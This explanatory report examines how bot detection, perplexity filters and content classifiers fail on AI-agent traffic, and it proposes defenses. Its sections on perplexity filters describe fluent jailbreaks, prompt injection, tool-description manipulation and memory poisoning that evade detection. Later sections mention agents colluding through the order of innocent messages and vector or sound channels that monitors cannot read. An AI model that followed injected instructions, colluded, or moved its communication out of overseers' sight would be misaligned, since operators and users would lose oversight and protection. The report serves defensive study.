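# Safety Defenses That Assume Human Senders, and How They Fail When AI Agents Talk to Each Other

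## What it means for a safeguard to assume a human sender

Many online safeguards check whether the sender of a request or message looks human. Websites ask visitors to solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Fraud software compares a visitor's mouse movements with those of real people. Some filters in front of AI systems measure perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and reject text that scores too high. These checks made sense when nearly all legitimate users were people. They work less well on AI agents, which now visit websites on people's behalf and write to one another.

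An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. These actions might include browsing a site, calling outside software or writing to another agent. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent service, and the user is the person or organization the agent acts for. If someone asks a shopping assistant to buy boots, the assistant is the agent, the company that runs it is the operator, and the shopper is the user.

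A human-likeness signal is a measurable property, such as fluent text or irregular mouse movement, that a safeguard takes as evidence of a legitimate human sender. No website can observe directly whether a sender is human. In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), by Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for site owners, "human detection" means detecting the patterns people produce when they use keyboards, screens and browsers. A server receives a network address, a line of text in which the browser names itself, and perhaps a login. It can also record the time and the visitor's rough location, but it has to infer anything else about the visitor.

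Many routine checks assume that the user is human. Gradient's *The Web Is Too Human for Agents* (2026) starts with the "impossible travel" rule, which flags an account that logs in from New York and then from Singapore 20 minutes later, since nobody can move that fast. An agent running in data centers on two continents can log in from both places within that time. Session timeouts assume that people walk away from their desks, device fingerprinting assumes one person per device, and rate limits assume human clicking speed. Gradient invests in companies that help agents log in to websites, so it has an interest in calling the web too human, but the checks it lists are ordinary.

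### The argument behind the safeguards

These safeguards measure different things, but the case for each of them has the same form:

- Premise about legitimate senders: legitimate senders show the human-likeness signal.
- Premise about attackers: attackers lack the signal, or can fake it only at a high cost.
- Conclusion: a sender without the signal is probably an attacker.

The argument has always had exceptions. Cloudflare points out that people who use screen readers, or whose employer routes their traffic through a shared proxy, also produce unusual patterns. The signal is also only an indirect measure of harm, so a human fraudster passes the check, while a search engine's crawler, which most site owners want, fails it. Site owners could tolerate these errors as long as the senders that weren't human were mostly the harmful ones.

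The premise about attackers is economic. Programs could always imitate people to some extent, so defenders tried to make good imitation cost more than the attack would earn. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore write that one of Cloudflare's detection products watches a whole session because copying human behavior across many pages costs a bot developer more than passing a single test.

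A detector built on this argument can flag a harmless message or session, which is a false alarm, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss.

Harmless agents break the premise about legitimate senders and so cause false alarms. They have honest business on the site and don't show the signal. The cost falls on the site owner as well as on the user, because an agent usually has a paying person behind it. Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, put it bluntly: block the agent and you block your customer. (They work at Cloudflare, which sells tools for serving agents.)

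Capable models break the premise about attackers, and so cause misses, because they can write fluent text and operate a browser cheaply. According to Gradient, a well-built agent with a suitable browser and network address already looks the same as a person in a site's firewall and session logs. Gradient invests in this field and gives no measured error rate for the claim. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) similarly reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let all ten of DataDome's automated test visitors through. DataDome sells bot detection, and many of those sites may not try to stop bots at all, so the result probably reflects missing defenses as much as failing ones.

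The two failures may also make each other worse. Developers whose harmless agents keep triggering false alarms have a reason to buy residential network addresses and software that simulates human behavior, and Gradient describes them as needing both. As more of them buy these tools, the tools are likely to get cheaper and better for attackers too.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how false alarms make a detector less reliable. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions, or 9,500. The other 990,000 sessions all come from people, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,900. So about 49% of its alarms are right. That is accurate enough to act on, at least if the website only shows flagged visitors one more puzzle.

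If half of the harmless sessions come from agents and the detector flags 80% of those, the 495,000 agent sessions produce 396,000 false alarms. The 495,000 human sessions produce another 4,950. The detector still catches the same 9,500 harmful sessions, but they make up only about 2.3% of its 410,450 alarms.

The share of agents doesn't have to reach half before the site owner notices:

| Agents' share of harmless sessions | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
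|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1% | 17,721 | 35% |
| 5% | 49,005 | 16% |
| 50% | 400,950 | 2.3% |

When all harmless visitors are human, the detector flags 95% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, so an alarm is 95 times as likely for a harmful session. When agents make up half of the harmless traffic, the detector flags 40.5% of harmless sessions, and an alarm is only about 2.3 times as likely for a harmful one. The odds that a session is harmful start at 1 to 99. An alarm brings those odds close to even in the first case but barely changes them in the second. The detector still recognizes non-human senders as well as before, but being non-human is now only weak evidence that a session is harmful.

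These figures assume that attackers don't adapt. If simple imitation cuts the catch rate from 95% to 50%, misses rise from 500 to 5,000, and the share of alarms that are correct falls further, to about 1.2%. The site owner could loosen the detector until it stops flagging agents, but it would then also miss harmful sessions that look like agents.

### Where agents meet these safeguards

The argument fails in somewhat different ways depending on who is receiving the traffic.

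When an agent uses a website built for people, it loads the same pages and fills in the same forms as they do. The site's safeguards judge visitors by behavioral signals, such as their pace, their mouse movement, whether they can solve a puzzle and whether their location is plausible. These signals are a less reliable way to separate people from attackers when harmless agents also use the site.

Agents also exchange text or structured messages, which use a fixed machine format such as JSON. These exchanges have no mouse movements to monitor, so a safeguard that looks for human-likeness has to find it in the wording, and even a harmless structured message does not read like ordinary prose. It also matters who runs the agents. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes closed systems, where all the agents work under one shared control system, from open ones,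 where agents from different developers meet. The developer of a closed system can know the senders without inspecting their style, which is not possible in an open system.

Vector messages consist of a model's internal numbers instead of words. A filter that scores the naturalness of text can't meaningfully assess them unless somebody first turns the numbers into text, and its result is then only as reliable as the translation.

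Older machine-to-machine traffic never relied on looking human. Programs have exchanged data for decades through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which accept a fixed set of requests in a documented format. A weather app that fetches a forecast typically presents a secret key, and the server checks the key and the format, not mouse movements. An agent that calls an API with a valid key therefore breaks neither premise. It can still cause trouble, because a valid key doesn't show whether the user wanted that particular request. Fortune (2026) reports that about 25% of developers now design APIs with agents as the main consumer, and that over half of them cite unauthorized agent access as a security concern.

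The boundary between human-facing traffic and API traffic is shifting. Galilee and colleagues describe WebMCP, a standard that lets a web page offer an agent a named action with defined inputs, such as "add an item to this list", so the agent no longer has to guess which button to click. When a site adopts WebMCP, part of its human-facing traffic becomes more like API traffic.

### Hard cases

A person might ask a chatbot for a complaint letter and paste the result into a web form. No agent is involved, because the person chose and carried out every action, but the signals can still conflict. The mouse movements are human, while the prose is a model's and 300 words appear at once without being typed. A perplexity filter would probably pass the letter, but a detector of machine-written text or unnatural typing might flag it. Whether the sender looks human therefore depends on which signal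 the safeguard measures.

A session that changes hands midway is harder for a safeguard to handle. Lee and Elmore give the example of a shopper who browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an automated assistant. They write that Cloudflare sees sessions shift from human to agent and back across tens of thousands of domains. A check at the start of such a session tests the person, not the agent that pays. A check that runs throughout will detect the change, but a stolen account could look much the same, because there too a program's habits replace the rightful owner's. For these sessions, it makes more sense to ask who is behind each action than to label the whole session human or automated.

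A 20-line script that reloads a ticket page every minute and presses "buy" is not an agent. By Wibowo and Polyzos's definition, a language model must determine an agent's course of action, and the script only follows fixed steps. But a harmless script and a harmless agent pose the same problem for a safeguard that looks for human-likeness, so the premise about legitimate senders had exceptions long before language models. Scripts were easier to manage because they required someone who could program, they tended to break when the page changed, and site owners could keep a list of the few they welcomed. Agents need no programming from the user and can handle unfamiliar pages, so there may be far more of them, doing far more varied things.

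### How much traffic is automated

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (September 30, 2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on its network is automated, with AI agents as the fastest-growing part. Cloudflare is well placed to measure this, since *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, estimates that over 20% of the web sits behind its network. But Cloudflare also sells bot management, and its announcement came with tools for controlling automated visitors and charging them for access.

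Whether bots make up more than half of web traffic depends on what one counts. In June, Cloudflare's public statistics service, Radar, showed bots at about 57% of HTML traffic, meaning requests for web pages themselves (PPC Land, 2026). TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), also drawing on Radar, puts their share of all web requests at 35.49% for July to September, up from 30.13% a year earlier. This share is probably lower because a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts along with each page, while many bots take only the text. Both figures count requests, not visitors, and IBM engineer Sandi Besen notes in IBM's *The web's top user?* that a single question to a research agent can set off some 20 searches.

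Most automated traffic comes from programs other than agents, including search engine crawlers, price scrapers and, increasingly, programs that collect training data. Weiss and colleagues put the last group at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026. Counts limited to AI are smaller. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) takes its figure from the data company 51Degrees, and that figure still includes bots that harvest content. Radar's closest category to agents is "user action", which covers visits that an AI service makes because a user asked for something. TechnologyChecker lists it at about 2.7% of AI crawling in July, which would put it well under 1% of all requests.

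Growth from this small base is fast, though estimates vary widely. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* reports growth of nearly 8,000% in a year among agents that click, fill in forms and make purchases. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, cites DataDome's figure of 41.5% growth in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A benchmark report by HUMAN Security, which protects websites from bots, covers more than a quadrillion interactions in 2025. As *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarizes it, agent traffic grew sharply that year but remained a tiny percentage of the total.

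In the worked example, the average website would therefore be near the top of the table, far from the 50% row. But more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic in the HUMAN Security data went to retail, streaming and media, or travel, so a shop or an airline may be several rows further down. Rijo also reports that AI requests to login pages, where false alarms do the most harm, rose eightfold in six months.

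Most of these numbers come from the kind of detector whose premises are in question, so they contain its errors. Cloudflare gives each request a bot score from 1 to 99, and its *Glossary* defines 1 to 29 as likely automated and 30 to 99 as likely human. Radar's shares of bot and human traffic are groupings of those scores, as Cloudflare's *Bot classes* (2026) explains. Fortune notes that detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known signature, so they count an agentic browser that imitates a person well enough as human. Changes in the detector also change the totals. Cloudflare's daily bot share rose from about 33% to about 40% within September 2026, and TechnologyChecker thinks a change in classification is a more likely cause than a sudden increase in new bots.

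## Perplexity filters that treat unlikely text as hostile

Perplexity filters flag or block text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Operators can use them to protect chatbots from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something its safety training taught it to refuse. The filters can also protect agents from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or another agent's reply, to make it act against its user.

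Perplexity filters assume that legitimate senders write text a language model rates as likely, and that attackers can't do the same or can do so only with great effort. The filters measure fluency, which isn't quite the same as being human. Language models write very predictable prose, so an agent that sends ordinary sentences passes easily. False alarms occur when agents send something other than sentences.

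### How the score works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. For a text x of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A token's surprise, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. If the tokens in a four-token text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their surprises are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits. The average is 1.5 bits, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among about 2.8 equally likely options.

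The simplest filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. This is easy to evade because perplexity averages over the whole text, so a long predictable passage can hide a short strange one. Suppose 96 tokens each have probability 0.1 and the last four each have probability 0.0001. The whole text has a perplexity of only about 13, compared with 10 without the last four tokens. A filter can instead score short stretches, or windows, and flag the text if any one of them scores too high. In this example, a window covering the last four tokens has a perplexity of 10,000.

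### The 2023 filters

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for strings of tokens that get a chatbot to comply with a harmful request when added to the request. The strings looked like gibberish, and those found using a freely available model often worked on commercial chatbots too. Two groups proposed perplexity filters against these strings within about a month of each other.

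Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts and about 175,000 harmless prompts from public datasets. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000. The rest scored above 200, except for those that still ended in the text the attack program starts from, a row of 20 exclamation marks. These didn't work as attacks, and they scored below 18 because a model can easily predict one more exclamation mark, even though the row looks odd to a person.

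A threshold alone still performed poorly, because some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, whereas the attacks were long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. On held-out test prompts, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but missed all 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand. Its F2 score, which combines misses and false alarms but gives misses more weight, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a plain threshold of 1,000. The classifier's figures work out to roughly one false alarm among some 26,000 harmless test prompts.

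*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter in which each of five chat models measured the perplexity of its own incoming prompts. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The filter therefore let plainly worded harmful requests through by design, leaving the model to refuse them, and only had to catch the gibberish that attacks added. At most 1% of the attacks got past a version that scored whole prompts, and none got past a version that scored 10-token windows.

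False alarms were a bigger problem. On ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat assistants, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed one 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with one model to 16% with another, even though the prompts and the rule for setting the threshold were the same. Jain and colleagues thought dropping about one in ten harmless queries would be untenable. They suggested passing high-scoring prompts to other defenses instead of discarding them.

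Jain and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter and tried to keep their strings fluent. These attackers almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% of their attacks passed the windowed one, and by that point the attack worked about as well as the harmful request alone. A shorter string did better, with 52% of attacks succeeding and 32% passing the windowed filter. The premise about attackers therefore had decent support in 2023, because fluency made the attack much weaker and the search already took 513,000 model evaluations. But the result depended on the search programs of the time, as Jain and colleagues acknowledged.

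### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Programs that write fluent attacks soon appeared. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, studied groups of agents that debate a question and reach a joint verdict. Their attacker knows only one agent but tries to sway the whole group, for example into judging a harmful request safe. They measured the perplexity of attack prompts and found that gibberish prompts of the 2023 type mostly scored above 6,000, while prompts from AutoDAN, one of the fluent programs, scored between 12 and 270.

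The prompts in AdvBench scored between about 5.6 and 320, and the filter's threshold was 350, so every fluent attack in that range would pass. AdvBench's requests are harmful but written in ordinary English, so their range is probably a fair guide to how ordinary prompts score. A threshold below 12 would catch all the fluent attacks but also block a lot of normal writing.

An attack that passes the filter can still fail. Liu and colleagues paired the agent known to the attacker with a second agent. Their fluent attacks swayed the pair about 94% of the time when the second agent ran Llama 3, but 4% of the time when it ran Vicuna, an older model. The perplexity filter doesn't explain the difference, since it would have let both sets of attacks through.

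Perplexity filters have the same problem with tool descriptions. Agents often choose among outside programs by reading a short description of each, so a seller can gain business by manipulating the description. *ToolTweak* (2025) compared the perplexity of manipulated descriptions with that of the original human-written ones, again using a GPT-2 model. The manipulated descriptions had lower perplexity on average, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely. Adding a minimum perplexity to the filter's maximum would make it reject honest descriptions for being too predictable.

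Combining perplexity with length separated the two groups fairly well in that experiment. But *ToolTweak* points out that a stronger classifier of this kind amounts to a detector of AI-written text, which attackers can evade. Among agents, it would also flag honest sellers who also use a model to write their descriptions, so it could not distinguish them from dishonest ones.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on an agent's long-term memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations. An attacker can plant a false entry there that changes the agent's answers weeks later. The filter measured each entry's perplexity with GPT-2 before the agent saved it, and discarded entries that scored above a threshold. The table gives the results for the new attack, MemPoison, and an older one, AgentPoison. Accuracy is the share of normal questions the agent answered correctly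 under the MemPoison attack.

| Perplexity threshold | MemPoison success | AgentPoison success | Accuracy on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88% | 39% | 86% |
| 150 | 87% | 17% | 85% |
| 100 | 66% | 0% | 78% |
| 75 | 40% | 0% | 71% |

A strict filter stopped the older attack completely. Against the newer one, lowering the threshold from 200 to 75 cut the success rate by a bit more than half, but four in ten attacks still succeeded. It also lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, because the filter discarded harmless memories that the agent needed. Only an operator who was very worried about poisoning would accept that trade-off.

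Some researchers have tried to improve detection using the same probabilities. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes checking each token separately, so that averaging doesn't mask a few unlikely ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, accept that fluent attacks can match the perplexity of ordinary prompts. They instead track entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token predictions are, and look for a sustained rise rather than isolated spikes. This may help with attack strings that a program has optimized. It seems less likely to help with an injection that a person or a capable model writes in clear English, since such text need not change the probabilities. A long list of random codes, however, would keep entropy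 high throughout.

### Harmless messages that look unlikely

Alon and Kamfonas found that harmless prompts with high perplexity tended to be single words and short phrases, especially those with code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, non-English words or odd symbols. Some one-word prompts, such as "yes" and "10", produced no valid score because a single token has no preceding text to predict it from. People type such things occasionally, but agents and the software they call send them constantly, as status codes, error messages and bare confirmations.

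JSON, the usual format for structured messages, can be partly predictable. It labels each value with a key, such as "order_id" or "status". In a list of orders, the same keys and brackets repeat in every entry, so after a few entries a model gives them high probability. The values are harder to predict, especially those that software generates at random.

A common example is the UUID, a long code that programs use to give each record a unique label. The random version has 128 bits, of which 6 are fixed and 122 are random. No model can predict random bits better than chance, so the total surprise of a UUID under any model must average at least 122 bits. If the model splits the UUID into 20 tokens, the average is at least 6.1 bits per token, which is a perplexity of about 69. This lower limit applies even to a model trained only on UUIDs. A model like GPT-2, which was trained mostly on web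 pages, will usually give a higher perplexity.

The minimum perplexity depends on how the model splits the text into tokens. For the same UUID, it would be about 17 with 30 tokens and about 197 with 16. Hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints of files, aren't random, but they look random to anyone who doesn't have the file. Software usually writes them in hexadecimal, where each character carries 4 bits. If the model splits a hash into two-character tokens, each token carries 8 bits, so the perplexity is at least about 256.

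Both scores are low compared with the 6,000 of gibberish attacks, so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 might let both codes through. But it would also let through every fluent attack that Liu and colleagues measured. Catching most of those attacks requires a threshold well under 270, which would also flag hashes and some UUIDs. No threshold separates harmless codes from harmful sentences because their scores overlap.

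A filter that averages perplexity over the whole message would let codes such as UUIDs through. Suppose an order record has 200 tokens, of which 180 are predictable formatting at 1 bit each and 20 belong to a UUID. The average is about 1.5 bits per token, for a perplexity below 3, and the record passes. But averaging also hides attacks in the long documents that agents read. If a 1,000-token web page has a perplexity of 10 apart from a 20-token gibberish string at 6,000, the page scores about 11. An operator who wants to catch that string has to score short windows of text, and a 20-token window over the UUID has a perplexity of 69 or more.

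High-perplexity text is evidence of an attack only if attackers are more likely than harmless senders to send it. That is probably true of gibberish typed into a chatbot, but not of a 64-character code in a file listing.

### Compressed messages

Developers also have a financial reason to send text that perplexity filters flag. Model providers usually charge by the token, and long inputs slow a model down, so developers use software to shorten prompts before sending them. LLMLingua, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2023, uses a small language model to score the tokens of a prompt and deletes many of the predictable ones, on the theory that the receiving model can infer the missing words.

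Deleting predictable tokens tends to raise perplexity, because those tokens kept the average surprise low. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, six carrying 1 bit of surprise each and four carrying 6 bits each. The average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8. If the compressor deletes the six predictable tokens and the other four keep their probabilities, the average rises to 6 bits and the perplexity to 64. In practice, the remaining tokens have usually lost some of the context that made them predictable, which raises perplexity further, although a deletion can occasionally make the next token easier to guess.

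The compressor and the filter may even use the same measure of predictability. The compressor removes predictable text, and the filter then flags what is left as unlikely. A developer who compresses more heavily pays less per message but probably triggers more false alarms.

### How often filters flag agent traffic

No measured false-alarm rate seems to be available for perplexity filters on tool outputs or messages between agents. The drop in accuracy of Wang and colleagues' agent is indirect evidence, but it comes from saved memories, not JSON or code.

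The nearest direct measurements are of a different kind of detector, classifiers trained to recognize prompt injection. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested these on harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, whose outputs are in JSON. A typical false alarm was a message confirming a password. Other detectors did far better. Horizon-Labs, for example, flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of the τ-bench ones.

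These classifiers don't measure perplexity, so their error rates don't apply to perplexity filters. But the comparison does weaken one common way of vouching for a filter, reporting its false alarms on ordinary text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that a detector's ranking on one agent benchmark helped predict its ranking on the other, but its error rate on ordinary text didn't predict its rate on tool outputs. The 2023 AlpacaEval results are therefore a poor guide to how a perplexity filter would treat agent traffic. Horizon-Labs's good results also show that a detector can process JSON without constant false alarms, so the format alone doesn't explain them.

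Even a modest error rate adds up because an agent reads many messages to finish one task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. If a perplexity filter kept the 8.9% rate that Jain and colleagues measured for a windowed version, and its errors were independent, an agent that reads ten harmless messages would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. A person can rephrase a blocked prompt, but an agent waiting for a shipping record can't get the database to reword it.

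### Possible repairs

An operator could set a low perplexity threshold for prose and higher ones for code and JSON. That should reduce false alarms, but the sender chooses the format, so an attacker can put a fluent English instruction inside a JSON field, where it will score well below a threshold high enough to allow hashes. The operator would also have to reset every threshold after replacing the scoring model, because perplexity scores from different language models aren't comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes. The paper instead computes perplexity from N-grams, or short runs of tokens, which makes scores easier to compare and interpret but doesn't make a random code any more predictable.

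Taking length into account, as Alon and Kamfonas did, has a similar weakness. Their classifier worked because the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short. A list of 50 file hashes is long and has high perplexity, the combination the classifier learned to treat as an attack.

Another option is to compute perplexity with a model trained on agent traffic. Alon and Kamfonas, Wang and colleagues, and *ToolTweak* all used versions of GPT-2, which is an odd choice for scoring text that software writes in 2026. A model trained on real tool outputs would learn the common keys, log formats and error messages, and would give them low scores. UUIDs and hashes would still be unpredictable, and fluent attacks would still get low scores. Some of those attacks might score even lower if the training data contained a lot of machine-written English. The operator would also have to keep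 attacks out of that data and retrain when agents start using new tools. Comparing a message with normal agent traffic is better than comparing it with web pages, but an attacker can imitate agent traffic too.

Parsing a message before scoring it looks more promising. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a filter that removes injected instructions. Software splits the JSON into keys and values, filters each one separately, and rebuilds the message. This was designed to avoid producing broken JSON, but a perplexity filter could use the same method. If a field should hold a UUID, ordinary code can check that it contains 32 hexadecimal characters in the right pattern, so the filter never has to score it. A field that passes this check has no room for a sentence of instructions.

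*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) uses a language model to extract only the data the agent needs, in the format the agent expects. It argues that tools often return more than the agent needs, attackers often hide instructions in the surplus, and those instructions typically fail a strict format check. For example, an agent that needs a delivery date can reject anything that isn't a date.

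Parsing gives a perplexity filter only limited help with the remaining fields, which have to hold free text, such as the body of an email or a product review. It cuts messages into shorter pieces, and perplexity is least reliable on short text. An injection in a review can also be a fluent sentence. For these fields, the operator needs to check any instructions in the text for what they would have the agent do, or limit the actions the text can trigger.

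## Structured, compressed and unreadable messages between agents

Perplexity filters score how likely a message's wording is, while content classifiers are designed to detect harmful meaning. Developers train these classifiers on text labeled harmful or harmless, often prompts that people typed into chatbots. This approach assumes that harmless messages resemble harmless human prompts and that harmful ones reveal their purpose in their wording. Both assumptions become less reliable as agents switch from sentences to formats with fewer words or none.

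### Ordinary sentences

Many agents write to each other in plain language because any language model can read it without the developers first agreeing on a format. People can read it too, which *Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of communication between agents, treats as the decisive advantage of plain language. The review also sees drawbacks, because sentences carry politeness and hedging that a machine doesn't need, and two agents may understand the same term differently.

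Content classifiers work best on messages like those chatbot users write, but agents write differently. A coordinating agent routinely gives orders, so the wording of "Disregard the earlier quote and use this one" doesn't show whether it is a correction or a prompt injection.

Messages that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that colluded through the order of their statements, each of which was true and innocent. A classifier that scores one message at a time would pass them all.

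### Messages with fixed fields

Two common protocols put agents' messages into JSON. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to one another. An MCP request to change a delivery might look like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
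  "params": {
    "name": "update_delivery",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1042",
      "date": "2026-12-11",
      "note": "Leave the parcel with the neighbor."
    }
  }
}
```

The "jsonrpc" field gives the version of the request format, and "id" lets the agent match the reply to the request. The "method" field shows that the request is a tool call, "name" identifies the tool, and "arguments" holds the details. An A2A message has a looser structure. It consists of parts that can each hold text, a file or structured data, so one part may be a whole page of prose.

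Developers use these formats mainly for reliability. Ordinary code can read a date from a labeled field, but reading one from a sentence requires a language model, which costs far more to run and may get the date wrong. The format doesn't necessarily save tokens, because the labels and brackets use tokens too.

A content classifier that receives the request above gets one short English sentence surrounded by labels and codes. An attacker could change the order number to send someone else's parcel to the wrong house, and the wording would still look harmless. Whether the request is harmful depends on who owns order A-1042, which the message doesn't state. The labels can also cause false alarms, as when the injection detector described above flagged two-thirds of the harmless outputs in one JSON-based test.

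### Formats that agents negotiate

Developers have to write support for each fixed format by hand. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents do this work themselves. In the paper's system, Agora, two agents can agree on a protocol document if they expect to exchange the same kind of message often. The document describes the format and the meaning of each field in plain text. A hash of the document serves as its name.

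Suppose one agent regularly asks another for the weather. It sends the request with the document's hash. If the second agent already has a routine (a small program) for that document, the routine handles the request without a language model. Otherwise, the model reads the document and answers. After enough repeats, it can write a routine. The agents return to plain language for rare requests and when a routine fails. In a demonstration with 100 agents, Agora cut costs about fivefold.

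Early on, a classifier can read the whole negotiation. Later it receives a hash of the protocol document and perhaps a few values, such as "3" in a field called "s". Without the document, it has no way to distinguish a 3 that means "cloudy" from one that means "delete the account". Protocol documents are in plain text, so an operator could keep a copy of each one and check it before agents use it. The hash would then show that the agents are citing the approved version, though not that they are following it honestly.

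Routines have one advantage for safety. A prompt injection needs a language model to act on it, and a routine that expects a temperature will probably fail when it receives a sentence. But Agora's agents go back to using the model when a routine fails, so an attacker might cause an error on purpose to get the injection to the model. An operator could prevent this by not passing the rejected message to the model.

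### Data sent as sound

Voice agents sometimes end up on the phone with each other. At a London hackathon in 2025, the developers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built GibberLink, which lets two such agents stop speaking and exchange structured data as tones. ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* describes the demonstration, in which one agent tried to book a hotel for a wedding and the other took the booking. ElevenLabs sells the voice software both agents used.

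The developers had told the agents to switch to tones if they believed the other side was also an AI. The tones came from ggwave, an existing open-source library, so the agents didn't invent the language. Starkov compared the method to the dial-up modems of the 1980s. An ElevenLabs employee called it "80% more efficient", but the company doesn't give a measurement to support the figure or say what it is a percentage of.

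A monitor that transcribes speech would get only noise from such a call. However, anyone with the ggwave library can decode the tones into text, and the demonstration showed parts of the conversation on screen. The operator therefore needs a monitor that recognizes the tones and decodes them before passing the text to a classifier.

### Messages made of vectors

Vector messages have no such decoder. A language model represents each token as vectors, or lists of numbers, and transforms them in a series of layers. At each layer, it stores a "key" and a "value" for each token in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that when agents exchange text, the sender's internal representations are lost and the receiver has to build its own from the words. If both agents run models with the same architecture, the receiver can load the sender's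 cache directly.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents built this way, called LatentMAS. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. Each agent reasons for up to 80 steps by feeding its last vector back into the model instead of choosing a word, then passes its cache to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. Compared with teams that communicate in text, LatentMAS produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens and ran 4 to 4.3 times faster, with up to 14.6% higher accuracy.

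Part of that saving comes from how wordy the text-based teams were. On a set of easy science questions, with the model Qwen3-4B, the text-based team produced 2,420 tokens and LatentMAS 581, but a single agent used only 724. LatentMAS was also the most accurate, at 98.6%, compared with 96.4% for the text-based team and 95.4% for the single agent.

Agents with different models can't load each other's caches directly. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache and merge it into another's. In one comparison, answering a question took 1,596 milliseconds when the sender passed on its analysis as text, including 1,312 to write 80 tokens. The cache route took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the conversion. Accuracy rose slightly, from 41.0% to 42.9%. Across their main experiments, the cache route was 2.5 times faster on average. Most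 of these experiments used very small models as receivers, so the gains may differ for the large models that run commercial agents.

It isn't certain how much of the benefit comes from communication. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) points out that LatentMAS changes both how each agent reasons and how the agents communicate, and that each change contributes to the gains. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) argues that higher accuracy alone can't show that information passed between agents. Both papers test this more directly by removing the message or replacing it with another, while leaving the rest of the receiver's work unchanged. If the answers stay just as good, the message probably didn't matter.

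*Beyond tokens* estimates that a vector can carry 1,000 to 10,000 times as much information per step as a token, though agents may not use all of that capacity. *HyLaT* (2026), which combines text with vector messages, found that two directions accounted for 70.5% of the variation among the vectors it examined. It also found that agents drew heavily on each other's earlier vectors, which suggests that the vectors carried some information.

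A content classifier can't read a message sent as vectors. According to *LCGuard* (2026), safety mechanisms for groups of agents usually check the text the agents generate or the actions they take, so these mechanisms don't restrict what passes through a cache. The *Systematic Survey* makes the broader claim that laws and company policies on agents universally assume people can read the agents' messages. "Universally" is probably too strong, but a rule that requires a company to keep transcripts would miss vector messages.

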